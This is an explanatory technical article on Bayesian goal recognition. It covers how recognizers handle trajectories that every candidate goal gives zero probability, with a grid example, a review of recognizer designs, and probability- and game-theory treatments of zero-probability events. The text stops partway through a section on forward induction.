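# Zero probability for unexplained behaviour in goal inference

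## How does an observer infer a goal, and when is a trajectory unexplained?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. Computer scientists usually call it goal recognition, and a program that does it a goal recognizer. The agent can be a person, a robot or a dot on a screen. *What's the Context?*, a 2021 survey of the field by Masters and Vered, lists medical support, self-driving vehicles and social care among the uses. In most methods, the observer starts with a list of candidate goals and favours those that best predict the trajectory, meaning the sequence of actions or states seen so far. When no goal on the list predicts the trajectory, many methods give it probability zero under every goal, and it is not obvious what the observer should conclude from that.

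### Inverse planning

A planner works out which actions would reach a given goal, and an observer who wants to infer the goal from the actions has to reverse that process. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed the name "inverse planning" for this, by analogy with the description of vision as inverse graphics (graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision recovers the scene). The inversion relies on the assumption, which they call the principle of rationality, that agents tend to pursue what they want as efficiently as they can, given what they believe. Without some such assumption, an observer who sees an agent step east learns nothing about where it is going.

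The calculation itself is Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g' \in G} P(o \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here *G* is the list of candidate goals, *g* is one goal on it, and *o* is the trajectory. *P(g)* is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. *P(o | g)* is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with goal *g* would have produced this trajectory. *P(g | o)* is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the trajectory. The denominator, or normalising sum, adds up likelihood times prior for every goal on the list, which makes the posteriors add up to one. It is also the probability that the observer gave to this trajectory before seeing it. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) defines the solution of a recognition problem by this formula.

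The likelihoods come from a planning model, a rule that assigns a probability to each action an agent with a given goal might take in each situation. If the observer sees every action, and every action has its intended effect, the likelihood is a product over steps:

$$P(o \mid g) = P(a_1 \mid s_1, g) \times P(a_2 \mid s_2, g) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid s_n, g)$$

where *sₜ* is the agent's situation just before its action *aₜ*. A single factor of zero makes the whole product zero, however well the goal predicted all the other steps.

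When the list and the planning model suit the agent, the method works well. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people a dot moving over a 17-by-9 grid with goals marked A, B and C, pausing at various points to ask how likely each goal was. In some layouts, the best routes to A and B both led around a solid wall. People rated A and B about equally likely until the dot had cleared the wall and taken a step towards one of them. In other layouts, the wall had a gap. If the dot went around the wall anyway, ratings for B dropped early, as they should, since an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. The best of the inverse planning models matched these shifts closely.

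The set-up favoured the method, though, because the experimenters told participants that each video showed an alien moving towards a goal, and the models allowed only the three marked squares as possible destinations.

### East, east, north

The method can fail even on a smaller grid. An agent starts on a grid with no walls and can move one square north, south, east or west at a time. Goal A is four squares east of the start, and goal B is four squares north. The observer considers these two goals, gives each a prior of 1/2, and expects the agent to always follow a shortest path. There is only one shortest path to A (four moves east) and only one to B (four moves north), so under each goal the planning model gives that path probability 1 and every other path probability 0.

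The agent moves east, east, north.

| Seen so far | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Normalising sum | Posterior of A | Posterior of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| east | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| east, east | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| east, east, north | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

After two steps, the observer is certain that the goal is A. Bayes' rule only applies to observations that had positive probability beforehand. The third step had zero probability, so the formula divides zero by zero and the result is undefined.

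B lost all its probability at the first step and cannot regain any, because zero times anything is zero. On its third move, the agent turns north from a square two east of the start and six moves from B, and a move north from there begins a shortest path to B. A strict observer who judged that move by itself would count it in B's favour, but B stays at zero. Engineers sometimes guard against this by hand. *HINT-Blimp* (2026), a system for inferring a person's intent from a robotic blimp, represents its beliefs as a set of sampled guesses and keeps a minimum number of guesses for every candidate goal, because otherwise one misleading cue could eliminate the true goal "with no mechanism for recovery".

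### Zeros that are easy to confuse

The example contains zeros of different kinds, and they call for different reactions.

B's likelihood of zero after the first step is ordinary learning. The planning model ruled out B, and its probability went to the other goal. Whether that was justified depends entirely on the planning model. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent who wants to make soup. It picks up an onion, chops it, picks up a plate, and then goes back to cooking. If no soup recipe in the recognizer's model includes picking up a plate, a recognizer that only checks whether some plan fits will reject soup outright, although nearly everything the agent did points to it. If other goals on the list allow for plates, soup's probability goes to them and the result looks normal.

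A trajectory is unexplained, relative to a list of candidate goals and a planning model, when every goal on the list has likelihood zero. The normalising sum is then zero, and no goal remains to receive any probability. With a different list or planning model, some goal might explain the same three moves.

The remaining zero, which the table does not show, is the prior of every goal outside *G*, because the sum in Bayes' rule runs only over the goals in *G*. Evidence cannot raise a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it. A list of goals treated this way is a closed candidate set. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its definition of the problem, as a finite set of candidate goals that contains the true goal. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) states the same assumption explicitly and calls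 it standard in the field, as does *GRAIL* (2026), another recent recognizer.

A closed set of goals can mislead an observer even while some listed goal still has nonzero likelihood. Suppose the agent on the grid is heading for a square eight moves east. The strict observer reports A with probability 1 for four steps, and the sum drops to zero only when the agent walks past A. If the observer allows for occasional mistakes, the sum may never reach zero. Say the trajectory has likelihood one in a billion under A and one in a trillion under B, with equal priors. Both goals explain the trajectory very poorly, but A has a posterior of 0.999 after normalising. The posteriors only compare the listed goals with each other. How poorly all of them explain the trajectory is visible only in the sum used to normalise, which many programs compute and then discard.

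### What may have gone wrong

At least seven different stories end with the strict observer recording east, east, north.

1. The agent wants something that is not on the list, for instance a goal C two squares east and four squares north of the start. All three moves lie on a shortest path to C.
2. The observer has the wrong model of how the agent plans or what it believes. The agent wants A, thinks a wall blocks the third square to the east, and is going around it.
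3. The agent wants A and made a mistake. It can still get there in three more moves, for a total of six where four would have done.
4. The agent moved east a third time and a faulty sensor recorded north.
5. The agent set out for A, changed its mind after two steps, and is now on its way to B.
6. The agent wanted B all along and went east first to mislead whoever was watching.
7. The agent has no goal. If it picks each move at random, this trajectory has probability 1/64, the same as any other three moves.

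*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) treats goal, plan, action, change of state and observation as separate links in a chain. This helps to distinguish an agent's slip, which occurs at the action, from a sensor's error, which occurs at the observation. Researchers do confuse the two. Masters and Vered found them using "noise" both for recorded events that never happened and for inefficient behaviour that did, and warn that someone who has dealt with one may believe they have dealt with both.

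The survey also covers most of the other explanations, usually as possibilities that recognizers exclude by assumption. By default, recognizers assume that the observer and agent share the same model of the world, and that the agent pursues a single, unchanging goal and is either unaware of being watched or indifferent to it. The shared model matters because an agent that acts optimally under its own model can look irrational to an observer who assigns different costs to its actions. Baker and colleagues made a version of the shared-model assumption in their 2009 models by setting the agent's beliefs equal to the actual layout of the maze. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) describes classical recognizers as relying on near-optimal behaviour. A deceiver can easily exploit this by starting along a shortest path to the wrong place, and a single step is enough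 to mislead the strict observer.

Three moves are not enough to tell which story is true, but more data sometimes is. Baker and colleagues open their 2009 paper with a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be heading to her next destination. They built a model for each explanation. The first gave the agent a single fixed goal and attributed every deviation to randomness in its choices, the second let the goal change along the way, and the third let the agent make a stop before reaching its final goal. All three gave every available move a positive probability, so none could produce zero divided by zero.

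They then computed the log probability of all the paths in an experiment under each model, where a higher number (closer to zero) means a better explanation. In the experiment with goals A, B and C, changing goals did best, at −641.9, against −651.6 for intermediate stops and −773.6 for a fixed goal with random deviations. In another experiment, people saw several paths by the same agent from different starting points. In many cases the paths bent through the same unmarked square, a repeated detour that is hard to explain by chance or a change of goal. Intermediate stops did best there, at −236.5, against −294.3 for changing goals and −457.2 for the fixed goal.

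An observer can always explain a trajectory by supposing that the agent has an unlisted goal. Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals fit any behaviour, and that an observer who may add intermediate stops freely can match any path as closely as desired. In the example, the goal "go two squares east and then one north" fits perfectly. So a trajectory is unexplained only because the observer has ruled out some goals. A sensible observer has to rule some out, or at least give the contrived ones a low prior, to avoid treating every mistake as intentional.

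Most of these models leave out the possibility that the agent has no goal. In the 2009 study, the experimenters told participants that they were watching intentional agents. In 2005, Baker and colleagues had named modelling irrational and random agents as a challenge for future work.

A program that reaches the third step still has to output something, and since Bayes' rule gives no answer, someone has to choose a convention. One obvious convention is to report zero for both A and B. That is correct only if the agent wants something else or nothing, but in five of the seven stories it is heading for A or B when it turns north. An observer who reports zero for both is assuming that the planning model and the sensors are right, that the agent has not changed its goal or tried to deceive, and that the fault therefore lies in the list of goals. But a closed candidate set is complete by assumption,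 so the list cannot be at fault.

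## Where do goal recognition methods assign zero probability?

There are usually many plans that would achieve a goal, so the likelihood of a trajectory is a sum over plans:

$$P(o \mid g) = \sum_{\pi} P(o \mid \pi)\,P(\pi \mid g)$$

Here *π* runs over complete plans, *P(π | g)* is the probability that an agent with goal *g* follows plan *π*, and *P(o | π)* is the probability that the observer sees trajectory *o* if the agent follows *π*. Many recognizers set *P(o | π)* to 1 if the plan contains the observed actions in the right order, and to 0 otherwise. The plan may have other actions between the observed ones, since observers often miss some.

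The sum is zero if none of the plans the method allows for *g* contains the observed actions. We call this the zero-likelihood rule. Recognizers differ mainly in which plans they allow, and a recognizer that allows fewer plans produces more zeros. In the all-zero case, the rule eliminates every candidate goal, as it did for east, east, north.

### Stored plans

The traditional method uses a plan library, a collection of plans prepared in advance. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) still called it the prevalent approach. A library usually has a branching structure. For example, making tea requires boiling water and finding a cup, and the water may be boiled in a kettle or a pan. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) compares library-based recognition to parsing. The library works like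 a grammar, and the recognizer checks whether the observed actions form part of a "sentence" that the grammar can generate.

If the grammar for a goal cannot generate the trajectory, the goal gets zero probability, though the reason may only be that nobody wrote the plan down. Some library methods attach probabilities to the stored plans, but according to Zhang and colleagues they do not allow for actions outside the plan. Masters and Sardina point out that there may be infinitely many ways to get from one place to another in a city or at sea, so a library of routes will miss most of them.

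### Plans made on demand

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the plan library with a model of what each action does. An ordinary planning program uses this model to work out plans for each candidate goal as needed. The recognizer keeps the goals that have at least one optimal plan containing the observed actions and drops the rest.

This is the strict observer from the previous section. When the agent moves east, east, north, the shortest route to A through the observed squares takes six moves, and the shortest route overall takes four. For B the numbers are eight and four. Both goals fail the test, so the recognizer returns an empty set. Further observations can't restore a failed goal, because any plan that contains the longer trajectory also contains the shorter one.

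The method can handle plans that nobody wrote down, but only if they are optimal, so a single wasted step eliminates a goal. A plan library can avoid this problem if its author includes inefficient plans that people are known to follow. Ramírez and Geffner showed in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016) that libraries can also be translated into planning problems. A faithful translation still excludes any plan missing from the library, so the zeros depend much more on which plans the recognizer allows than on whether it stores or generates them.

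### Comparing costs

In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner replaced the yes-or-no test with a comparison of costs. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, restate the method and examine it closely. For each goal, a planner finds the cheapest plan that complies with the observations, at cost *c(g, o)*, and the cheapest plan that does not, at cost *c(g, ¬o)*. The recognizer converts the difference into a likelihood:

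$$\Delta(g) = c(g, o) - c(g, \neg o)$$

$$P(o \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta \Delta(g)}}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta(g)}}$$

It then multiplies by the priors and normalises. The positive constant *β* sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to avoid unnecessary cost.

Ordinary planners don't take observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner add a kind of checklist to the planning problem. The planner can tick item three, for example, only by performing the third observed action after ticking item two. They ask for a plan that reaches the goal with the last item ticked to get *c(g, o)*, and one that reaches the goal with it unticked to get *c(g, ¬o)*.

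For east, east, north, the difference is 6 − 4 = 2 for A and 8 − 4 = 4 for B. With *β* = 1, the likelihoods are 0.119 for A and 0.018 for B. With equal priors, the posteriors are 0.87 for A and 0.13 for B, whereas the 2009 method ruled out both goals for this trajectory.

These likelihoods are rough because the formula compares the best plan of each type and ignores how many plans there are. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, goal L has two optimal paths and goal R has 3,003, and the agent's steps so far lie on an optimal path to each goal. If agents picked among their optimal paths at random, these steps could be much stronger evidence for L than for R. But the formula gives both goals the same probability, because the cost difference is zero for both. The normalising sum is therefore a poor guide to how surprising the trajectory was.

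The fraction is positive for every finite difference, so inefficiency alone never makes it zero. It is zero if no plan for the goal complies with the observations. This follows from two conventions that Masters and Sardina state in footnotes to their 2019 paper: the minimum cost over an empty set of paths is infinite, and *e* to the power of minus infinity is 0.

Such a zero can be wrong, even though it requires that the agent's actions make the goal impossible. Suppose a cook wants a boiled egg, has only one egg and drops it. No plan that includes dropping the egg ends with a boiled egg, so "boiled egg" gets likelihood zero, but the cook did want one. The infinite cost shows that the agent can no longer succeed, whereas a likelihood of zero rules out that the agent was ever trying to.

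### Finding the way

For an agent travelling across a map, Masters and Sardina simplify the cost difference in two stages. First, they replace the cheapest non-complying path with the cheapest path of any kind:

$$\Delta_1(g) = c(s, o, g) - c(s, g)$$

where *s* is the start, *c(s, o, g)* is the cost of going from the start to the goal through the observed places, and *c(s, g)* is the cost of going there directly. They prove that this equals the 2010 difference except when every optimal path to the goal passes through all the observed places.

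The cost of the route up to the agent's current location *n* is the same for every goal, so it cannot affect how the goals rank. Dropping it leaves

$$\Delta_2(g) = c(n, g) - c(s, g)$$

which needs only the start and the current location. After east, east, north, the agent is three moves from A and five from B, and both were four moves from the start. The differences are −1 and 1, which give posteriors of 0.73 and 0.27. The ranking is the same as before, but the observer is less confident.

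Neither simplification changes where the zeros fall. If the agent can retrace every move, a goal it could reach at the start stays reachable, so no goal gets zero. One-way moves can make goals unreachable. Masters and Sardina's standard example is an airport observer trying to work out which boarding gate a passenger is heading for. Suppose the passenger leaves the terminal through a one-way exit. Every gate now has infinite cost, so the normalising sum is zero. Masters and Sardina define the solution as a probability distribution over the candidate goals, and they require only that some path runs from the start through the observed places. The passenger's path meets this requirement, so the definition covers the case even though the method has no distribution to return.

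### Recipes and the plate

Zero probabilities become common again when the planner may use an action only as part of a prescribed way to carry out a task. In 2018, Höller and colleagues extended planning-based recognition to hierarchical task networks, which break large tasks into smaller ones and eventually into single actions. "Make soup" might break down into picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. A valid plan contains only the actions that some breakdown of the task produces.

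The recognizer that Zhang and colleagues describe gives the planner an artificial top-level task with one option for each candidate goal, and requires the plan to contain the observed actions in order. The planner picks an option and breaks it down. If it finds a plan, the chosen option is the recognizer's answer.

The test rules out soup when the cook picks up a plate because the planner finds no breakdown of "make soup" that includes the plate, and the test cannot record that the other actions fit. In a planning model without recipes, the cook could pick up the plate whenever it was within reach, which would add an action or two. The 2010 formula would then lower soup's likelihood but keep it as a candidate.

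Zhang and colleagues tried this on a real instance of the recognizer, with a cook making spaghetti carbonara. The recognizer identified the dish correctly from the original actions. When they inserted a single action, adding milk to another container, it returned carbonara and vanilla pudding. When they inserted a different action instead, adding spaghetti to a third container, no plan fitted and the recognizer failed. An irrelevant action therefore does not always produce a zero. If some other recipe uses the action, the recognizer can explain it by adding a goal that the cook does not have. This was a demonstration on one problem, so it does not show how often such failures happen.

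### Zeros produced by computation

The zeros described so far follow from the observer's model, so a faster computer would produce the same ones. Other zeros arise because a program ran out of time, memory or numerical precision, so they are not evidence about the agent.

A planner can run out of time even when a plan exists. Zhang and colleagues warn about this because planners for hierarchical tasks often hit their time limits. To avoid running the planner on every goal, their recognizer collects at most five goals for which the planner finds a plan that fits the observed actions. It computes posteriors only for those, so all other goals get zero probability. They tested it in a kitchen with more than 1,000 possible goals. After the first 20% of the cook's actions, the true goal was among those collected in only 22.3% of cases. In the rest, it got zero probability, although the cook had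 done nothing to rule it out. After 60% of the actions, the true goal was included in 99.8% of cases.

Sampling can also produce zero probabilities. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2011) deals with agents that are unsure about the state of the world, such as someone searching drawers for an object. The recognizer simulates an agent with each goal many times, and estimates the likelihood as the fraction of simulations that contain the observed actions. The simulated agents choose at random, with better actions more likely, so every available action has positive probability. But the estimate is still zero if no simulation contains the observed actions. If their true likelihood is 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of 100 simulations will contain them. With 10,000 simulations, the chance is below 0.01%.

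Ramírez and Geffner tried 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulations per goal and got good results with 1,000 or more. But the agents in their tests always took the action that the recognizer's planner rated best. An agent with unusual habits would produce trajectories that the simulations rarely match, so the recognizer would need many more simulations.

Particle filters can permanently lose a goal. A particle filter holds a fixed number of guesses, called particles, about what the agent is doing. After each observation, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that particle gave to the observation. It periodically draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights. If it draws 100 particles independently, a goal with a true posterior of 1% has a 37% chance of getting none, and later evidence for that goal cannot restore it. If the next observation has probability zero under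 every remaining particle, all the weights become zero and the filter cannot continue, even though a goal it dropped earlier might have explained the observation easily.

Some programs remove goals to save time. Masters and Sardina describe a 2017 recognizer by Vered and Kaminka that removes a goal when the agent turns away from it by more than a set angle. If the agent has to walk around a building, the recognizer could remove its true goal. A later system by Vered and colleagues removes a goal when the agent leaves a region it must cross to reach that goal, but reinstates the goal if the agent comes back, which Bayes' rule could not do once the goal's probability was zero.

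Finally, a program can fail because a goal fits the trajectory too well. In a maze with only one route to each goal, no path to the true goal avoids the observed squares, so the cost *c(g, ¬o)* is infinite and the difference is minus infinity. The likelihood in the 2010 formula correctly approaches 1 as the difference falls towards minus infinity, but a program that computes the numerator and denominator separately gets infinity divided by infinity. When Masters and Sardina ran the 2010 formula in such a maze, it returned no distribution. Their two simpler formulas identified the true goal in 0.005 seconds or less. A user who saw only the missing output could easily have concluded that no goal fitted.

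### What the program returns

When every goal is ruled out, Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method returns an empty set, which accurately shows that no goal passed the test. Höller and colleagues' recognizer finds no plan and so names no goal. The 2011 sampling method divides zero by zero if no simulation for any goal matches, and Ramírez and Geffner do not say what the program should do then.

Pereira and colleagues exclude unexplained behaviour by definition. They require the true goal to be on the list and the observed actions to belong to a valid plan for it, and they define a solution as a non-empty set of goals. Their experiments nevertheless include spurious actions that belong to no such plan. The method can handle these because it doesn't check whether each action belongs to a valid plan. It uses landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal requires. In its simplest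 form, it scores each goal by the fraction of that goal's landmarks the agent has achieved, so an irrelevant action leaves the score unchanged. If every goal scores zero, they all tie, and a rule that returns the top scorers returns the whole list.

A programmer can also patch the strict observer by going back to the original prior, keeping the last posterior that was defined, or replacing zeros with a small number such as 0.001. If the program replaces the likelihood of the whole trajectory for every goal, the numbers cancel and the result is again the prior. If it replaces the zero at each step, A has one such step and B has two, so A comes out much more probable than B.

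For east, east, north, the choice of rule determines the answer:

| Rule | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep goals with a fitting optimal plan | rejected | rejected |
| Go back to the original prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep the last defined posterior | 1 | 0 |
| Replace each zero step with 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |
| Compare costs (2010 formula, *β* = 1) | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Use only the start and current square (*β* = 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
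| Count landmarks | tied | tied |

(For the fourth row, the strict observer chooses evenly between moves that begin a shortest path. In the last row, the only landmark for each goal, apart from the start, is the goal square itself.)

The agent made the same three moves each time. An observer who reads "A, 0.9995" cannot tell that the strict model had ruled out A and that the number depends on which patch the programmer chose.

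### The list is still closed

None of these rules can identify a goal that is missing from the list, and current recognizers still rely on the list being complete. In 2021, Masters and Vered suggested goals outside the known set as a topic for future work. Their survey's large table of which papers relax which assumptions has no column for the assumption that the list is complete.

*GRAIL* (2026) learns from demonstrations how agents with each candidate goal behave, including their habits and inefficiencies. It then picks the goal whose learned behaviour is closest to the observed actions, measured by average squared error. This error is always finite, so the method always picks a goal, even when none matches well. The paper lists the closed set of goals as its first limitation and says that handling goals outside the set would take additional tools, such as novelty detection, goal discovery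 or generating hypotheses during recognition.

Gusmão and colleagues use large language models to recognize goals. Their prompt requires a score between 0 and 1 for every candidate goal, with the scores adding up to one, so a valid answer cannot indicate that none of the goals fits. One small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, still named no goal in most problems, although the true goal was always on the list. An empty answer from that model is a sign that the recognizer failed, so an observer cannot use it to infer anything about the agent.

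The problems used to test these methods share the assumption. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that nearly all recent planning-based approaches use one of two related sets of test problems. They criticise the existing data for including only one plan per goal, when real agents may reach the same goal in different ways. In one example, they generated five plans for stacking blocks in a certain order and hid half the actions in each. A leading recognizer identified the goal in only one of the five.

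Their new test set removes that bias but keeps the closed list, because the procedure that generates each problem draws up candidate goals and then adds the true one. A recognizer can therefore do well on these tests without handling a missing goal sensibly, which may help explain why so few papers say what their program should do when every goal gets zero probability.

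## What can be concluded after an event of probability zero?

Programmers can choose their own convention for the all-zero case because probability theory does not supply an answer. The usual definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

$$P(g \mid o) = \frac{P(g \text{ and } o)}{P(o)}, \quad \text{provided that } P(o) > 0$$

Multiplying both sides by *P(o)* shows why the proviso is needed. If *P(o)* is zero, the equation becomes *P(g | o)* × 0 = 0, which holds for any value of *P(g | o)*. After east, east, north, the strict observer could therefore give A a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 without contradicting any earlier probability. *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities* (Pruss, 2015) shows that one person's probabilities for ordinary events can be combined with the probabilities someone else would adopt after events of probability zero, and the result is still consistent.

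After seeing the third move, which the strict model makes impossible, the observer can still deduce that at least one of the model's assumptions is false, but not which one.

Even that conclusion holds only if probability zero means impossible, as it does on the grid but not in every setting. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, gives the example of a fair coin tossed forever. Each infinite sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, yet one of them has to occur. If an observer recorded a walker's position as exact points in continuous space, every path could likewise have probability zero under every goal, including the true one. Those zeros would not be evidence against any goal, so statisticians compare probability densities instead.

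### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended avoiding this position by reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would give even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of one in a million, because if the probability were zero, astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change one's mind.

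The strict observer's priors for A and B are 1/2 each, so they already satisfy the rule. The problem is that the likelihoods can be zero under both A and B. To avoid this, the observer has to give every possible trajectory a positive probability, for instance by allowing for mistakes or by reserving some probability for unlisted explanations.

Nobody can follow the rule completely. At most *n* mutually exclusive possibilities can have a probability of 1/*n* or more, so only countably many can have positive probability. If the goal could be any exact point in a room, almost every point must get probability zero. This matters little in practice, because the observer can divide the room into small regions and give each one a positive probability.

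Learning is a more serious problem, because it creates new zeros. Bayes' rule treats an observation as certain, so once the observer has learned that the first step was east, "the first step was north" has probability zero. If the sensor was faulty, the observer can never find out. Earman concludes in *Believing the Unbelievable* that starting without zeros gives only brief protection. An observer can avoid this particular problem by treating "the sensor recorded east" as certain and "the agent went east" as likely.

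People do not always behave as Bayes' rule predicts. *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (2017) proposes detective stories as a natural test, because the culprit is often someone nobody suspected. In 20% of cases, participants went from a prior of zero to high confidence in a single step. They may not have updated by Bayes' rule, or they may have used "zero" to mean "very unlikely".

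### Deciding in advance what to believe next

Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi reversed the usual order of definition. They took conditional probability as basic, so that *P(g | o)* can have a value even if *P(o)* is zero. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, lists the rules that such probabilities must obey. Any event has probability 1 given itself. Given any fixed condition, the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up in the normal way. And if event *V* is part of *X*, which is part of *U*, then

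$$P(V \mid U) = P(V \mid X) \times P(X \mid U)$$

When *P(X | U)* is positive, the equation is equivalent to the ratio definition. When *P(X | U)* is zero, the equation does not constrain *P(V | X)*, so the observer has to choose a value.

The rules require the observer's reactions to different surprises to be consistent with one another. Let *X* be the event that the agent leaves every shortest path to A and B within three moves. Suppose the observer decides that, given *X*, there is a 3% chance that the agent wants A and moves east, east, north, and a 1% chance that it wants B and makes the same moves. After seeing those moves, the observer must give A a probability of 3/4. But the rules do not determine the 3% and 1%. Earman objects that telling people to choose some set of conditional probabilities is empty advice, since they wanted to know which set to choose.

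Lexicographic probabilities, which Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) developed for game theory, make the choice easier to see. The observer keeps an ordered list of probability distributions and turns to a later one when the earlier ones give the observation probability zero. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, use the example of a coin. The first distribution allows only heads and tails, the second covers landing on an edge, and the third covers landing on one of two marked spots. Someone who learns that the coin landed on neither face turns to the second distribution and concludes that it landed on an edge. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid also prove that, for a finite number of possibilities, such a list is equivalent to a full set of conditional probabilities that obeys the rules above.

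For the trajectory east, east, north, the inferred goal can depend on the order of the list. If the second distribution describes agents that make exactly one mistake, A gets probability 1. If it describes agents that change their goal exactly once, B gets probability 1, because the agent must have set out for A and then switched to B.

### Letting the errors shrink to zero

One could try to avoid choosing an order by giving mistakes a small positive probability, applying Bayes' rule, and taking the limit as that probability goes to zero.

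Suppose an agent errs with probability δ on each move. When it errs, it picks evenly among the moves that do not begin a shortest path to its goal, and otherwise it picks evenly among the moves that do. An agent heading for A makes two correct moves and then one error, which could have been north, south or west:

$$P(o \mid A) = (1-\delta)^2 \times \frac{\delta}{3}$$

An agent heading for B makes two errors. After the first, it could get closer to B by going north or west, so the second error could have been east or south. The final move north is correct, but so was west:

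$$P(o \mid B) = \frac{\delta}{3} \times \frac{\delta}{2} \times \frac{1-\delta}{2}$$

Dividing the first expression by the second gives 4(1 − δ)/δ, which grows without limit as δ approaches 0. With equal priors, A's posterior therefore approaches 1.

This assumes that both kinds of agent err at the same rate. Suppose instead that agents heading for B still err at rate δ, but agents heading for A err only at rate δ³. Then A's single error is less probable than B's two errors together, and A's posterior approaches 0. If agents heading for A err at rate δ², A's posterior approaches 0.8.

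| Error rate of agents heading for A | Posterior of A at δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| δ | 0.973 | 0.997 | 0.9997 | 1 |
| δ² | 0.813 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
| δ³ | 0.307 | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0 |

Multiplying δ² by a suitable constant produces any limit between 0 and 1. Yet all three rows approach the same strict planning model, in which nobody ever errs. The limit depends on the relative sizes of the error probabilities, which can't be recovered from the strict model because it sets them all to zero.

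Hájek describes the same difficulty in geometry. If a point picked at random on a globe lies on the equator, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere should be 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the ratio definition gives no answer. One can approximate the equator by thinner and thinner strips, which give 1/2 if they are evenly shaped and more than 1/2 if they are always wider in the west.

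For an observer who has good reason to assume equal error rates, a goal that has become improbable can become probable again, which cannot happen for the strict observer. If the agent's fourth move is also north, each goal requires two errors, and A's posterior is 0.8 whatever the value of δ. If the fifth move is north too, A requires three errors and B requires two, so B's posterior approaches 1 as δ approaches 0.

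### Moves that an equilibrium rules out

Game theorists have studied this problem for decades. An equilibrium specifies a strategy for each player such that nobody gains by changing theirs alone. It often implies that certain moves never happen, but whether a player is right to avoid such a move can depend on how the others would respond, which depends on what they would then believe. Game theorists call these off-path beliefs. Milchtaich explains that Bayes' rule cannot provide them, and that the standard solution is to specify them along with the strategies.

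In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Reinhard Selten assumes that players can make any available move by mistake, with some small probability, so every part of the game can be reached. He calls these mistakes trembles, and he accepts an equilibrium if it is the limit of equilibria in games with smaller and smaller trembles. An observer who follows Selten would treat the turn north as a mistake by an agent whose goal hasn't changed. The observer would expect the next move to be east or south if the goal is A, and north or west if it is B.

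Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made beliefs an explicit part of the solution. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's strategy must be optimal from every point in the game onwards, given the player's beliefs there. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives for some sequence of strategies that assign every move positive probability and approach the equilibrium. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, report that perfect and sequential equilibrium coincide in generic games, those without special coincidences in the payoffs.

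Kreps and Wilson require that some suitable sequence exist, but not that its error rates be equal. Every row in the table above meets their requirement, so an observer who asks only for consistency may conclude A, B or anything in between. Streufert shows in *Consistency Implies That Plausibility Has a Mass Function* that consistent beliefs imply a plausibility number for each action, and that a path's number is the sum of its actions' numbers. On the grid, these numbers correspond to the exponents of δ. With equal error rates, A's path totals 1 and B's totals 2, so A is more plausible. With A's errors at δ³, the totals are 3 and 2, so B is more plausible.

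Kreps and Wilson suggested that a surprised player moves on to a "second most likely hypothesis" about the strategies in use. They claimed that a single such hypothesis can always explain consistent beliefs. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987) gives a counterexample and points out that such a hypothesis, even where it exists, conflicts with the assumption that nobody will deviate again. Similarly, if the best explanation for the grid agent's turn north is carelessness, it is odd to predict that its remaining moves will be perfect.

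### Assuming that the move had a purpose

A surprised player could instead assume that the opponent made the move deliberately and ask what it was for. Game theorists call this forward induction. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2001) formalises it with the concept of strong belief. A player strongly believes something if she is certain of it at the start and stays certain as long as the moves she has seen are compatible with it.

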